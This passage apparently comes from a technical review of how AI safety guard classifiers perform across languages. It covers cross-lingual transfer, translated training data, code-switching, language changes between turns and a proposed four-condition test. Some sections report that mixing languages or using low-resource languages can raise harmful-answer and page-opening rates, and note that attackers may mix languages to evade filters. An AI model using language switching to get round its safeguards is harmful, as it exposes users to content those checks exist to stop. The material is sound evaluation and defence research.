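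| | English | Mean of 11 new languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST-Base (279 million parameters) | 83.7 | 81.5 | 77.7 (Thai) | 85.7 (Javanese) |
| CREST-Large (560 million parameters) | 86.3 | 84.8 | 82.6 (Icelandic) | 86.3 (Javanese) |

Classifiers lose little when used in a language they weren't trained on, and for Assamese and Sindhi, labelled data in the language itself would hardly have helped. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.1, slightly higher than the 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi.

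The choice of training cluster mattered only for the Indic languages. On six of these, a classifier trained on Chinese scored 82.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 86.3. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the two classifiers scored less than a point apart. Training on both Chinese and Hindi gave the best result in both regions (87.6 and 87.4, respectively), though it doubled the number of examples.

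However, F1 on these benchmarks is a poor measure of false positives. HarmBench and StrongReject, two of the six, consist only of harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the same classifier would score 67 there. CREST-Large scored 78.1 on it in English and 68.6 in Thai. On two other multilingual tests, CREST-Large scored 93.3 on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, but only 69.8 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from a classifier that flags too much in every language. That would also explain why the smaller model does better in Javanese than in English.

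### Training on every language the guard will serve

The alternative is to train on all the target languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, assembled 1.91 million pairs of prompts and responses in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest are real conversations with chatbots. The strongest resulting guard, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 87.1 for harmful prompts on translated held-out data, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

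Other benchmarks gave a less even picture. The table compares that guard with the smallest in the family, which has 0.5 billion parameters:

| F1 | 7B, English | 7B, multilingual | 0.5B, English | 0.5B, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxicity) | 91.3 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 | 70.3 | 33.2 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

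The small guard does slightly better than the other guard on the English versions of RTP-LX and MultiJail, but about 12 points worse on the multilingual versions. A developer who chose between the two by either English score would have chosen the one that does worse on multilingual inputs, despite the warning five years earlier about English development data.

Some of these drops include results in languages the guards had not trained on. PolyGuard's training data lacks four of the nine non-English languages in MultiJail (Bengali, Javanese, Swahili and Vietnamese). The collapse on XSafety is probably partly due to the test itself, because ten of the eleven detectors that Kumar, Jain and colleagues tried on it lost nearly half or more of their English score. PolyGuard also scored lower on prompts that mix languages than on English ones.

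### When the script becomes a sign of harm

Multilingual training data can teach a classifier to use a prompt's language as a cue for its label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own safety classifier, describes an early version trained on data in which only the harmful prompts had been translated, so every Chinese example was harmful. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as evidence of harm, and labelled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" unsafe with near-total confidence. A held-out sample of the same data would not have exposed the problem, because it would have contained no harmless Chinese either.

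The developers then translated each harmful prompt, along with a harmless one on the same topic, into 46 languages besides English. They report the following error rates for the 0.8-billion-parameter guard. Their averages are consistent with the 17 languages in PolyGuard's test set, so their "Indic" group appears to contain only Hindi and their "Southeast Asian" group only Thai.

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
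|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
| European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |

In Hindi and Thai, the guard flags about two in three harmless prompts. The F1 of 66 understates this problem. The figures in the table imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of about 60.

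*HaloGuard 1.0* compares false-positive rates in other languages with an English rate of 4.3%, and concludes that all of them are well above the English level. But the 4.3% comes from seven other benchmarks. On the same test as the other languages, the English rate is 22.1%, which is about the same as the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, and higher than those for the European languages. If the developers used the same threshold throughout, switching to a different English test raised the false-positive rate fivefold, while switching from English to Chinese within one test made almost no difference.

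The remaining failure is harder to explain than the original one. Script alone can't account for it, because Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean also have non-Latin scripts. The developers blame thin coverage, saying that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest share of harmful examples in the training data. But their own breakdown contradicts this, with harmful examples making up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The amount of data per language is also similar across these groups.

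The guard separates harmful from harmless prompts less well in Hindi and Thai than in English, in addition to any language offset. An upward offset alone would raise false positives but reduce missed harm, whereas both error rates are higher in Hindi and Thai than in English. Raising the threshold until false positives fell to the English level could only increase the share of harm missed. A version with 4 billion parameters did little better, with false-positive rates of 60.7% in Hindi and 52.6% in Thai.

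### Safety and language inside the model

A chat model's internal representations of language and harm can overlap before anyone trains a guard classifier. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for this overlap in three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using prompts in eight languages. They split the models' internal activations into features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe each activation with a few active features out of many. For each layer and language, they selected the five features most associated with a harmful reply and the five most associated with the language of the prompt. They then measured how similar the directions of the two sets were, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

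In Llama and Qwen, the overlap was greatest in the late layers (0.30 and 0.34 on average), where the safety signal was also strongest. In Gemma's late layers, it was only about 0.1. In terms of the simplified formula, the harm direction u and the language shift v_L are partly parallel in some models, so an output layer that responds to one tends to respond to the other.

Interventions support this reading. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful replies. Llama and Qwen also wrote substantially less Hindi, but Gemma kept answering in Hindi. In another test, they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and suppressed the Vietnamese features linked to harmless replies. Qwen, in which the two languages' features were most alike, largely stopped answering in Vietnamese, while Llama, in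 which they had almost nothing in common, kept answering in Vietnamese as before.

English shared the fewest safety features with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. That is awkward for the common practice of training in English and hoping for transfer, though it doesn't show that the practice fails. Five features are a small part of what a model uses, the prompts were translations, and the experiments concern chat models that decide whether to refuse, not guards. (The Qwen model is the one that PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter guard started from, but fine-tuning may have rearranged its features.)

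### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

A model may fail often in Swahili because it is weak at refusing harmful requests in general, because Swahili is hard for it, or because particular requests came out oddly in translation. An overall failure rate mixes these together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their test-takers were chat models, and a refusal counted as a safe response. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

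P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and

- θ_j is the model's general safety, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L;
- β_i is the difficulty of the prompt in English;
- γ_L is the general difficulty of the language;
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language;
- α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

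In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. A model with θ = 2, given a prompt with β = 1 and α = 1, responds safely in English with probability σ(1), or 73%. In a language with γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 62%. If the prompt also has a gap of τ = 1.5 in that language, it falls to 27%.

The data alone can't determine these values, because raising γ_L and lowering every τ_iL by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their gaps close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most gaps towards zero unless the data support a large one.

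Researchers tested 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each prompt. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of the audited Grok responses showed a failure to understand, so incomprehension explains little of this difference. On XSafety, a different benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, including some GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail. Configurations of the same model are not independent, so the count of 22 overstates the number of separate cases, but it is enough to rule out a simple rule that safety declines as a language gets rarer.

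Prompt-specific gaps were more common in the rarest languages. After accounting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were largest for requests about physical matters such as theft and weapons.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although poor translations produced some of the worst cases. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a helpful answer was not a safety failure. Native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues treat this as only a plausible cause.

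The fitted model could also predict responses in a language left out of the fitting, scoring safe responses higher than unsafe ones 87.5% of the time, so much of what makes a prompt or a model unsafe carries over between languages. But the data are refusals by chat models, and a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. Measuring a guard this way would also require harmless prompts, with false positives counted as failures.

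### Translating before classifying

Another way to avoid collecting labels in every language is to translate each message into English and give it to an English classifier. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system for 132 languages. A detector identifies the language, the translation model mBART turns the text into English, and a 3-billion-parameter model classifies the translation.

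They tested it on 500 model responses and on translations of them into the 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% on the English originals and 70.4% over all the languages. Since the content was the same and the classifier did well on the English, nearly all of the 27-point loss must have come from translation, either into the other language or back out of it. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific failures of their translation model. Even after further training, that model averaged 19 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) for languages that mBART had not originally covered, compared with 40 for those it had.

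A translator can also remove the evidence that the classifier needs. If it renders an insult as a neutral word, the English text is harmless and even a perfect classifier would pass it. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system has a limited grasp of native slang and culturally specific harm. But the design keeps the policy in one place, so an operator who changes the rules has to retrain only the English classifier, and a better translator improves the whole system.

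### Choosing between the three designs

| Design | What it needs | Typical source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every target language | Labelled or translated data in each | Uneven data, and language used as a cue for harm |
| Train on selected languages | A pre-trained model that covers the targets | Weak alignment in rare languages |
| Translate, then classify | A good translator for each language | Meaning lost in translation, and added delay |

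No experiment has yet compared all three on the same test with the same underlying model and labels. Bansal and Mishra come closest by comparing the first two. CREST-Large, which had no fine-tuning data in French, Italian or Portuguese, had an average F1 score of 85.8. PolyGuard's 0.5-billion-parameter guard, which had trained on all three languages, had an average of 85.9. CREST had an advantage because the six benchmarks include test data from the dataset it trained on. Even so, this comparison and the Assamese and Sindhi results make it doubtful that translating the same training data into one more language helps much if the model was already pre-trained on that language.

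Adding languages can also make a classifier worse in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an uncontrolled expansion filled the training set with translated harmless prompts and reduced the share of harmful English prompts that the guard caught. The developers had to cap the number of examples from each non-English language and protect the English ones. X-Guard's 70% isn't comparable with the other figures because it covers far more languages and comes from a different test. Translating first could still be the better choice for a language that has a good translator but little presence in the classifier's pre-training data.

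### What translated tests leave out

Nearly all the scores so far come from translated tests. A translation keeps the topics, and often the phrasing, of the English original. Messages originally written in the other language contain slang, abbreviations and local subjects that no translator of English prompts would produce. If the training data are also translations, a guard can do well on the test partly because the training and test data were produced in a similar way.

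Kumar, Jain and colleagues trained two versions of their 7-billion-parameter guard, one only on translated data and the other only on real conversations. On their translated test, the first scored 85.0 and the second 64.7. Both scored 74.6 on a group of other multilingual benchmarks, so the 20-point advantage was specific to the translated test. Translation may not fully explain that advantage, because the two kinds of training data also covered different harms. Sexual content dominated the real conversations, while non-violent crime and hate were the largest categories in WildGuardMix, the source of both the translated training data and the test.

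Labels are another difficulty, because PolyGuard's translated examples inherit theirs from English. To check them, Kumar, Jain and colleagues had three people per language label 50 English texts and their translations. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But the same people judged both versions, which makes agreement likely. The check also tests whether the translation preserved the English meaning, not what speakers would think of a message they met in their own language and setting. Alpha between the individual annotators was only 0.46, so even the labels for a single text were uncertain.

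Automatic translation checks can be unreliable in the languages where they would be most useful. In a pilot on Amharic, the model that the *HaloGuard 1.0* developers used to verify translations rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched off this verification for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Their results by language group include no African languages, although these make up 8.4% of the training data.

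The few tests built around local content give mixed results. On IndicSafe, which has safety labels based on local norms, CREST-Large scored 81.8 on the Indic texts and 84.9 on English translations of them, so the change of language lowered its score by only 3 points. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which also has culture-specific labels, it scored 56.8, far below its average of 86.3 on the six English benchmarks. DuoGuard, a guard that averaged only 73.2 on those six benchmarks, scored highest on Cultural Kaleidoscope, with 76.6. English-only guards were also tested on this set, which suggests that its texts are in English. If so, CREST-Large's drop came from unfamiliar content or from local judgements about what is harmful, rather than from the language.

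## Language switching within messages and between turns

The cross-lingual experiments used texts in one language at a time. Many people use two or more languages in the same conversation. Code-switching mixes languages within a message, as in "Can you send me the factura por favor today". In cross-turn language switching, each message is in one language, but the language changes from one message to the next.

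Measures of language mixing can pick up the first kind and miss the second. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, use several of them to describe the reasoning that language models write before answering. The code-mixing index is the share of words outside the text's most common language:

(w₁ + w₂ + … − the largest wᵢ) / (n − u)

Here wᵢ is the number of words in language i, n is the total number of words, and u is the number that belong to no particular language. The I-Index is the share of pairs of neighbouring words in which the language changes.

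In the example, three of the nine words are Spanish, so the code-mixing index is 0.33. The language changes at two of the eight pairs of neighbouring words, so the I-Index is 0.25. If a user writes nine English words in one message and nine Spanish words in the next, both measures are 0 for each message. For the two messages joined together, the code-mixing index is 0.5, the highest possible with two languages, but the I-Index is 0.06.

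### How four-language speakers switch

Many people in Curaçao and Aruba use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu, a creole with few digital resources. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 university students there to hold two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, the first about university life and the second about local food and culture. The researchers counted a switch whenever the main language of a student's message differed from that of their previous one.

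Only 13 of the 479 messages (about 3%) mixed languages. Switching languages between messages was much more common. Between 28% and 67% of students did it at least once, depending on the topic and the chatbot. Testing a guard only on mixed-language messages would therefore have left out most of the language changes in these conversations.

The students' choice of language may have depended on the topic. Papiamentu and Spanish made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of messages about culture, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It was significant among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5 (2.8% and 22.4%), while the share hardly changed among the 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers didn't assign chatbots at random, so the contrast between the two groups may come from the students. If language does depend on topic, the language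 and subject of a guard's input will often change at the same time.

The chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged students to stay in English, and five minutes is a short observation period. Rates could be very different in other settings. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Bing search logs in which about 27% of entertainment queries mixed languages.

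### What a classifier receives

Guards differ in how much of a conversation they read. Kumar and colleagues, who built PolyGuard, note that the guards Aegis and DuoGuard were trained on single pieces of text. Llama Guard can classify a message as part of a longer conversation, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). An operator can also pass a guard only the last few messages.

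Suppose a user writes several messages in English and then changes to Spanish for the rest of the conversation:

| The guard reads | Its input after the switch | Possible causes of error |
|---|---|---|
| The last message | Spanish | Weaker performance in Spanish, missing context |
| The last k user messages | Both languages for k − 1 messages, then Spanish | Weaker performance in Spanish, trouble with two languages at once, some missing context |
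| The whole conversation | Both languages from then on | Weaker performance in Spanish, trouble with two languages at once |

A guard that reads only the last message gives a Spanish message the same score whether the previous message was in English or Spanish, so the switch doesn't affect its accuracy beyond the usual gap between the two languages. But the guard can't use earlier messages as context. If a user complains in English that a neighbour's dog barks all night, then asks in Spanish how much it would take to make sure it doesn't wake up, the second message looks harmless on its own.

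When a threat is split across two messages in different languages, a guard model can recognise it only if it reads both messages and connects them. Guards that accept whole conversations vary in how well they judge them. On one human-written test corpus, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports an AUROC of 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard.

A switch can also cause errors before the text reaches the classifier. Some systems first identify the language and then choose a translator or classifier for it. If a session starts in English and such a system identifies the language only once, it will send later Spanish messages to the English classifier. Bush and colleagues warn against fixing the language this way, because users may not yet have decided which language they will use later.

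Identifying the language of every message avoids this problem, but it is difficult with short texts, and the students' messages averaged between 6 and 11 words. A one-word message such as "burro" could mean butter in Italian or donkey in Spanish, and only the earlier messages show which. Bush and colleagues point out that the widely used tool langid.py doesn't cover Papiamentu. GlotLID covers more than 1,600 languages, including Papiamento (as Aruba spells it), but it doesn't directly detect two languages in one message. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to label the messages and then corrected the labels by hand, but a live service can't hand-correct the label for every message.

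Tokenisation matters more when users switch language within a message than between messages. A user who adds a Spanish ending to an English verb, or types Hindi words in Latin letters, can produce word fragments that were rare in training. Switching between messages doesn't affect how the tokeniser splits each one. But some languages need more tokens for the same content, so a fixed-size context window may hold fewer messages after a switch to one of them.

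### Guard models on mixed-language prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested eleven guards on the Code-Switching Red-Teaming set, which contains synthetic prompts that each combine many languages. For seven of the guards, the scores on the English versions match those on MultiJail to two decimal places, so the English prompts appear to be the same. MultiJail also has versions of its prompts that are each entirely in one non-English language. The table puts the two sets of results side by side:

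| F1 | English | Many languages mixed | One non-English language at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| Google Moderation | 83.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 38.5 |
| Perspective API | 53.8 | 32.5 | 45.4 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 94.1 | 88.6 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 94.4 | 84.1 | 73.6 |

Llama Guard 2 loses nearly 12 points on code-switched prompts, while Google's classifier loses only a point and Llama Guard 3 loses none. With a second set of labels, Llama Guard 3 drops from 79.4 to 79.2. Kumar and colleagues write in a table caption that all models get worse on code-switched data, but in the main text they make an exception for Llama Guard 3.

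In the last column, nine of the ten guards with usable figures do better on mixed prompts than on prompts entirely in one non-English language. The exception, Perspective API, scores 13 points lower on mixed prompts. (DuoGuard is left out because its mixed-language scores appear to be in the wrong columns.) For most of these guards, mixing languages therefore doesn't seem to lower scores beyond the drop already seen on non-English prompts.

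Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on a second dataset, Aegis, whose safety prompts they tested on the guards in English, fully translated and code-switched. PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter guard scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 on translations and 85.1 on mixed prompts. Ten of the eleven guards did better on the mixed prompts than on the translations. A likely reason is that the mixed prompts still contain English words, and guards detect harm best in English.

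The first dataset poorly represents how people mix languages. In Bush and colleagues' conversation data, mixed messages usually combined English with one other language, whereas an attacker might combine many languages in one prompt to get past a filter. MultiJail's prompts are also meant to be harmful, so the scores in the table provide little evidence about false positives on harmless mixed messages.

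Tests of language switching are better when they follow linguistic rules about where speakers can change language, or when bilingual people write the texts. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues use such rules in *Lost in the Mix* to generate mixed-language versions of established comprehension tests.

### Mixed queries written by bilingual people

Zeng and colleagues took the second approach for search engines. Three of the researchers, native Chinese speakers who are also proficient in English and Japanese, rewrote English search queries to include Chinese or Japanese but left the documents in English. Most of the search models they tested rank each document by how similar its representation is to the query's.

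Mixing Chinese into the English queries lowered the average score of e5-large-v2, a model built mainly for English, from 47.2 to 35.3, and that of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger multilingual model, from 69.9 to 66.2. In plots of e5-large-v2's query representations on two of the datasets, the mixed queries formed a separate cluster from the English ones. This separation resembles the language offset that can push a classifier's scores over a threshold, although here the two sets of queries are partly in the same language.

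Zeng and colleagues also tested how well models classify the sentiment of tweets. This time a language model helped produce the mixed-language versions. Accuracy with e5-large-v2 fell from 74.0 on English tweets to 57.5 with Chinese mixed in and 63.1 with Spanish. With Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0, a multilingual model, it fell from 64.8 to 56.9 with Chinese and 62.1 with Spanish.

The drops for e5-large-v2 are larger than most of those for the guards. But the experiment compares mixed text only with English text. An English-centred model might have scored even lower on tweets entirely in Chinese, so the results don't show how much of the loss comes from mixing and how much from Chinese.

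### Which language a chat model answers in

Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) ran the most direct test of cross-turn switching in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*. They used 182 conversations of 3 to 19 turns from MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn skills. In 113 of them, the model has to remember and connect things the user said earlier. In the other 69, it has to keep following an instruction from the first message, such as a limit of four words per item.

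The researchers translated all of them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini then checked the translations and corrected about 18% of the turns. Five chat models answered the last message of each conversation under four conditions:

1. The whole conversation is in English.
2. The whole conversation is in the other language, X.
3. The conversation is in English and the last message is in X.
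4. The conversation is in X and the last message is in English.

One measure was language fidelity, which is the share of replies in the language of the last message. These are the averages over the four languages:

| | English, then X | X, then English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

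When a user switched from English to another language, all five models usually replied in the new language. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 nearly always replied in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always continued in the other language.

Kim and colleagues call the second behaviour "context-anchoring", but the term fits only one direction of switching. A model anchored to its context would also have stayed in English when the user switched from English to another language. The term is just as hard to apply to switches between two other languages. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% from Arabic to Spanish.

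Conversation length also affected some models. After a switch back to English, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English 82.4% of the time in conversations of up to five turns, but 60.9% in those of eleven or more. Telling GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Command R+ to answer in the language of the latest message made almost no difference.

Models are also unreliable when one message contains two languages. In *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, Oh, Yoo and Oh gave leading models prompts that mixed English and Korean, some with the instruction in one language and the content in the other. Even the best models often answered in the wrong language.

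Training can change which language a model answers in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, trained models on about 1,000 simple mixed-language examples, using a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. This greatly reduced the errors, including in language pairs that weren't in the training data. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't fix the problem. If so few examples can have this effect, a company that fine-tunes a chat model for another purpose should check that it hasn't changed the model's choice of language by accident.

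The language a model replies in also affects guards that read whole conversations. If a user switches from Spanish to English, a model like GPT-5 would reply in English, while a model like Claude Opus 4.5 would keep answering in Spanish, so the conversation would alternate between the two languages. Two services with the same guard and similar users could therefore give the guard quite different inputs.

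### Whether accuracy stays stable

Kim and colleagues also measured whether the replies completed the task, with GPT-4o as the judge. They conclude that accuracy remains stable when the user switches, though they report no significance test for this. These are the results, again averaged over the four languages:

| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
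| All English | 57.1% | 71.4% | 54.4% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| All X | 58.7% | 70.1% | 48.5% | 40.3% | 11.3% |
| English, then X | 59.2% | 70.9% | 48.9% | 42.9% | 15.0% |
| X, then English | 52.5% | 70.4% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 11.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are clearly stable, but DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 50.0% when every message was in English to 37.7% when only the last one was. But DeepSeek scored only 40.3% when every message was in the other language. Most of the 12-point loss therefore occurs without any switch, and comes from DeepSeek being worse at the task in those languages.

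GPT-5, by contrast, scores lower after a switch back to English than in either language alone, so weakness in one language can't easily explain the drop. The drop appears in all four languages. Three repeated runs from Spanish to English averaged 50.2%, so the low score for that pair wasn't due to one unlucky run.

Some of GPT-5's drop may still be noise. Its average rose from 52.5% to 55.1% when the researchers added the instruction about reply language, although the instruction barely changed the language it replied in. Each average covers 728 replies, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points if the replies are independent. They aren't fully independent, because they come from the same 182 conversations in four languages.

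The accuracy measure also ignores the language of the reply. After a switch back to English, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the task in 49.9% of cases, but only 7.7% of its replies were in English, so at most 7.7% were both correct and in English. For GPT-5, at least 47.6% were both. A reply in the earlier language may not bother a user who switched by accident, but it will bother one who needs to forward the answer to an English-speaking colleague.

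The experiment tests one language switch, at the end of a conversation that somebody else had written, in four languages with plenty of training data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They are also chat models rather than classifiers, and a model can answer a question correctly but misjudge how harmful it is.

### Changing the language of one part of the input

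An AI agent that uses tools receives text from several sources, which can be in different languages even if the user never switches. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied these languages separately in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests that each pointed to a web page, and recorded whether the model opened the page and whether its answer was harmful.

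With the page in English, the models opened it for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the requests in six other languages, on average. In four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so the rise wasn't just a general tendency to open more pages.

Translating the page but leaving the request in English had no consistent effect on how harmful the answers were. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the four smallest models and 3.1 in the four commercial ones. Most answers were still in English. When the researchers required the commercial models to answer in the page's language, 57.4% of answers were harmful, compared with 50.3% when the models answered in English.

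These results suggest that the languages of the request and the answer matter more than the language of the page, and that a foreign-language page isn't a problem in itself. A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless answers from the four smallest models when they had to write in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% either gave the language as the reason for not answering or contained nothing usable. A test of language switching in chat models needs to count refusals separately from these other answers, because otherwise a confused model will look safe.

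There seems to be little direct evidence on how guard models perform when a user changes language between turns. In the closest test, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request in otherwise English agent transcripts. Many smaller guards changed some of their verdicts, while the strongest models changed very few. Neither this test nor Nawal and colleagues' main experiments include a condition where the request and the surrounding text are in the same non-English language, so they don't show how much of any decline in performance comes from mixing languages and how much from the non-English language itself.

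### A four-condition test for guard models

Kim and colleagues' four conditions would work for a guard that reads whole conversations. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) uses the same layout for speech and text, changing the earlier user turns, the current one, both or neither. For a guard, the developer would take a set of harmful conversations, translate them and measure how many the guard misses in each condition. The results might look like this:

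| Earlier messages | Last message | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 10% |
| English | Hindi | 21% |
| Hindi | English | 17% |
| Hindi | Hindi | 20% |

A developer who ran only the first two conditions would conclude that switching to Hindi costs 11 points. But some of that cost would come from Hindi even without a switch. To separate the two, let C be the extra error from having the earlier messages in Hindi, M the extra error from having the last message in Hindi, and S the extra error from a change of language between them. If these costs simply add up, the four error rates are

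- English then English: e
- English then Hindi: e + M + S
- Hindi then English: e + C + S
- Hindi then Hindi: e + C + M

Adding the two switched conditions and subtracting the two unswitched ones leaves 2S:

S = ½ [(21 + 17) − (10 + 20)] = 4 points

Scores are 10 points lower with Hindi throughout than with English throughout, so the drop from Hindi in the earlier turns (C) and the drop from Hindi in the last message (M) add up to 10. The two switched conditions differ by 4 points, so M − C = 4, which gives M = 7 and C = 3. When the conversation switches from English to Hindi for the last message, 7 points of the 11-point drop come from that message being in Hindi and 4 from the switch.

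The same formula, applied to Kim and colleagues' accuracy scores, gives a switching cost of about 5 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, 2 points each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and less than half a point for the other two. DeepSeek scored 2.6 points lower after switching back to English than it did in the other language. Its estimated cost is larger than that drop because an English last message should have made the task easier. For a model with about 50% accuracy, the margin of error on this estimate is roughly 5 points if the replies are independent. The data are therefore compatible with no switching cost, or with a modest one that the claim of stable accuracy would hide.

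A guard test would need more conversations than Kim and colleagues used. If errors are independent and occur at the rates in the table, 500 harmful conversations per condition would give S a margin of error of about 3.3 points, barely enough to detect an effect of 4 points. A margin of 1 point would take about 5,400 conversations per condition. Fewer may be enough in practice, because a guard that misses a conversation in one version is likely to miss it in the others, and these shared errors cancel out.

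The developer should run the same test on harmless conversations, using the same threshold in all four conditions. A guard might flag any conversation with two languages more readily, catching more harm but also flagging more harmless users. The test also needs conversations whose last message can only be understood from the earlier ones. If every last message is harmful on its own, a guard could ignore the context and still perform just as well when the language switches.

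A guard that reads only the last message always has S = 0, because the earlier messages never reach it. Any performance loss from switching languages between turns must then come from another part of the system, such as a router that identified the language at the start of the session, so it makes sense to test the whole system as well as the guard.

S is limited because it averages the two directions of switching. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both of its single-language results when the user switched from English, and lower than both when the user switched back. If that difference is real, an average penalty of 2 points describes neither direction well. Four conditions aren't enough to estimate a separate penalty for each direction, so the developer should report all four error rates as well as S.

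A similar comparison can measure the effect of mixing languages within a message. Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful messages in English and 20% in Hindi. If half of the words in each message are in Hindi and the effects of the two languages average out, it should miss about 15%. A rate of 18% would mean that mixing adds 3 points to the miss rate. Averaging is a rough assumption, since the label may depend on a single harmful word and the language it is in. The developer can check whether the language of the key words matters by making two mixed versions of each message, one with those words in English and one with them in Hindi.

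Translating the same conversations isolates the effect of language, but it leaves out the topic changes that may come with a real switch. The test also has a single switch at the end, whereas students in Bush and colleagues' cultural conversations often moved back and forth between English and Papiamentu. A developer with many bilingual users would therefore also need to label a sample of real messages sent just after a switch, and compare the guard's errors on them with its errors on other messages in the same language.

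## Natural shift compared with out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

The four-condition test estimates how well a guard works for people who switch languages for reasons unrelated to the guard. It doesn't show how well the guard handles people who switch languages to evade it, or whether the guard should judge messages in unfamiliar languages at all. These three questions have separate measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

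### Three definitions

The natural-shift risk of a model f is its average loss over the deployment distribution q:

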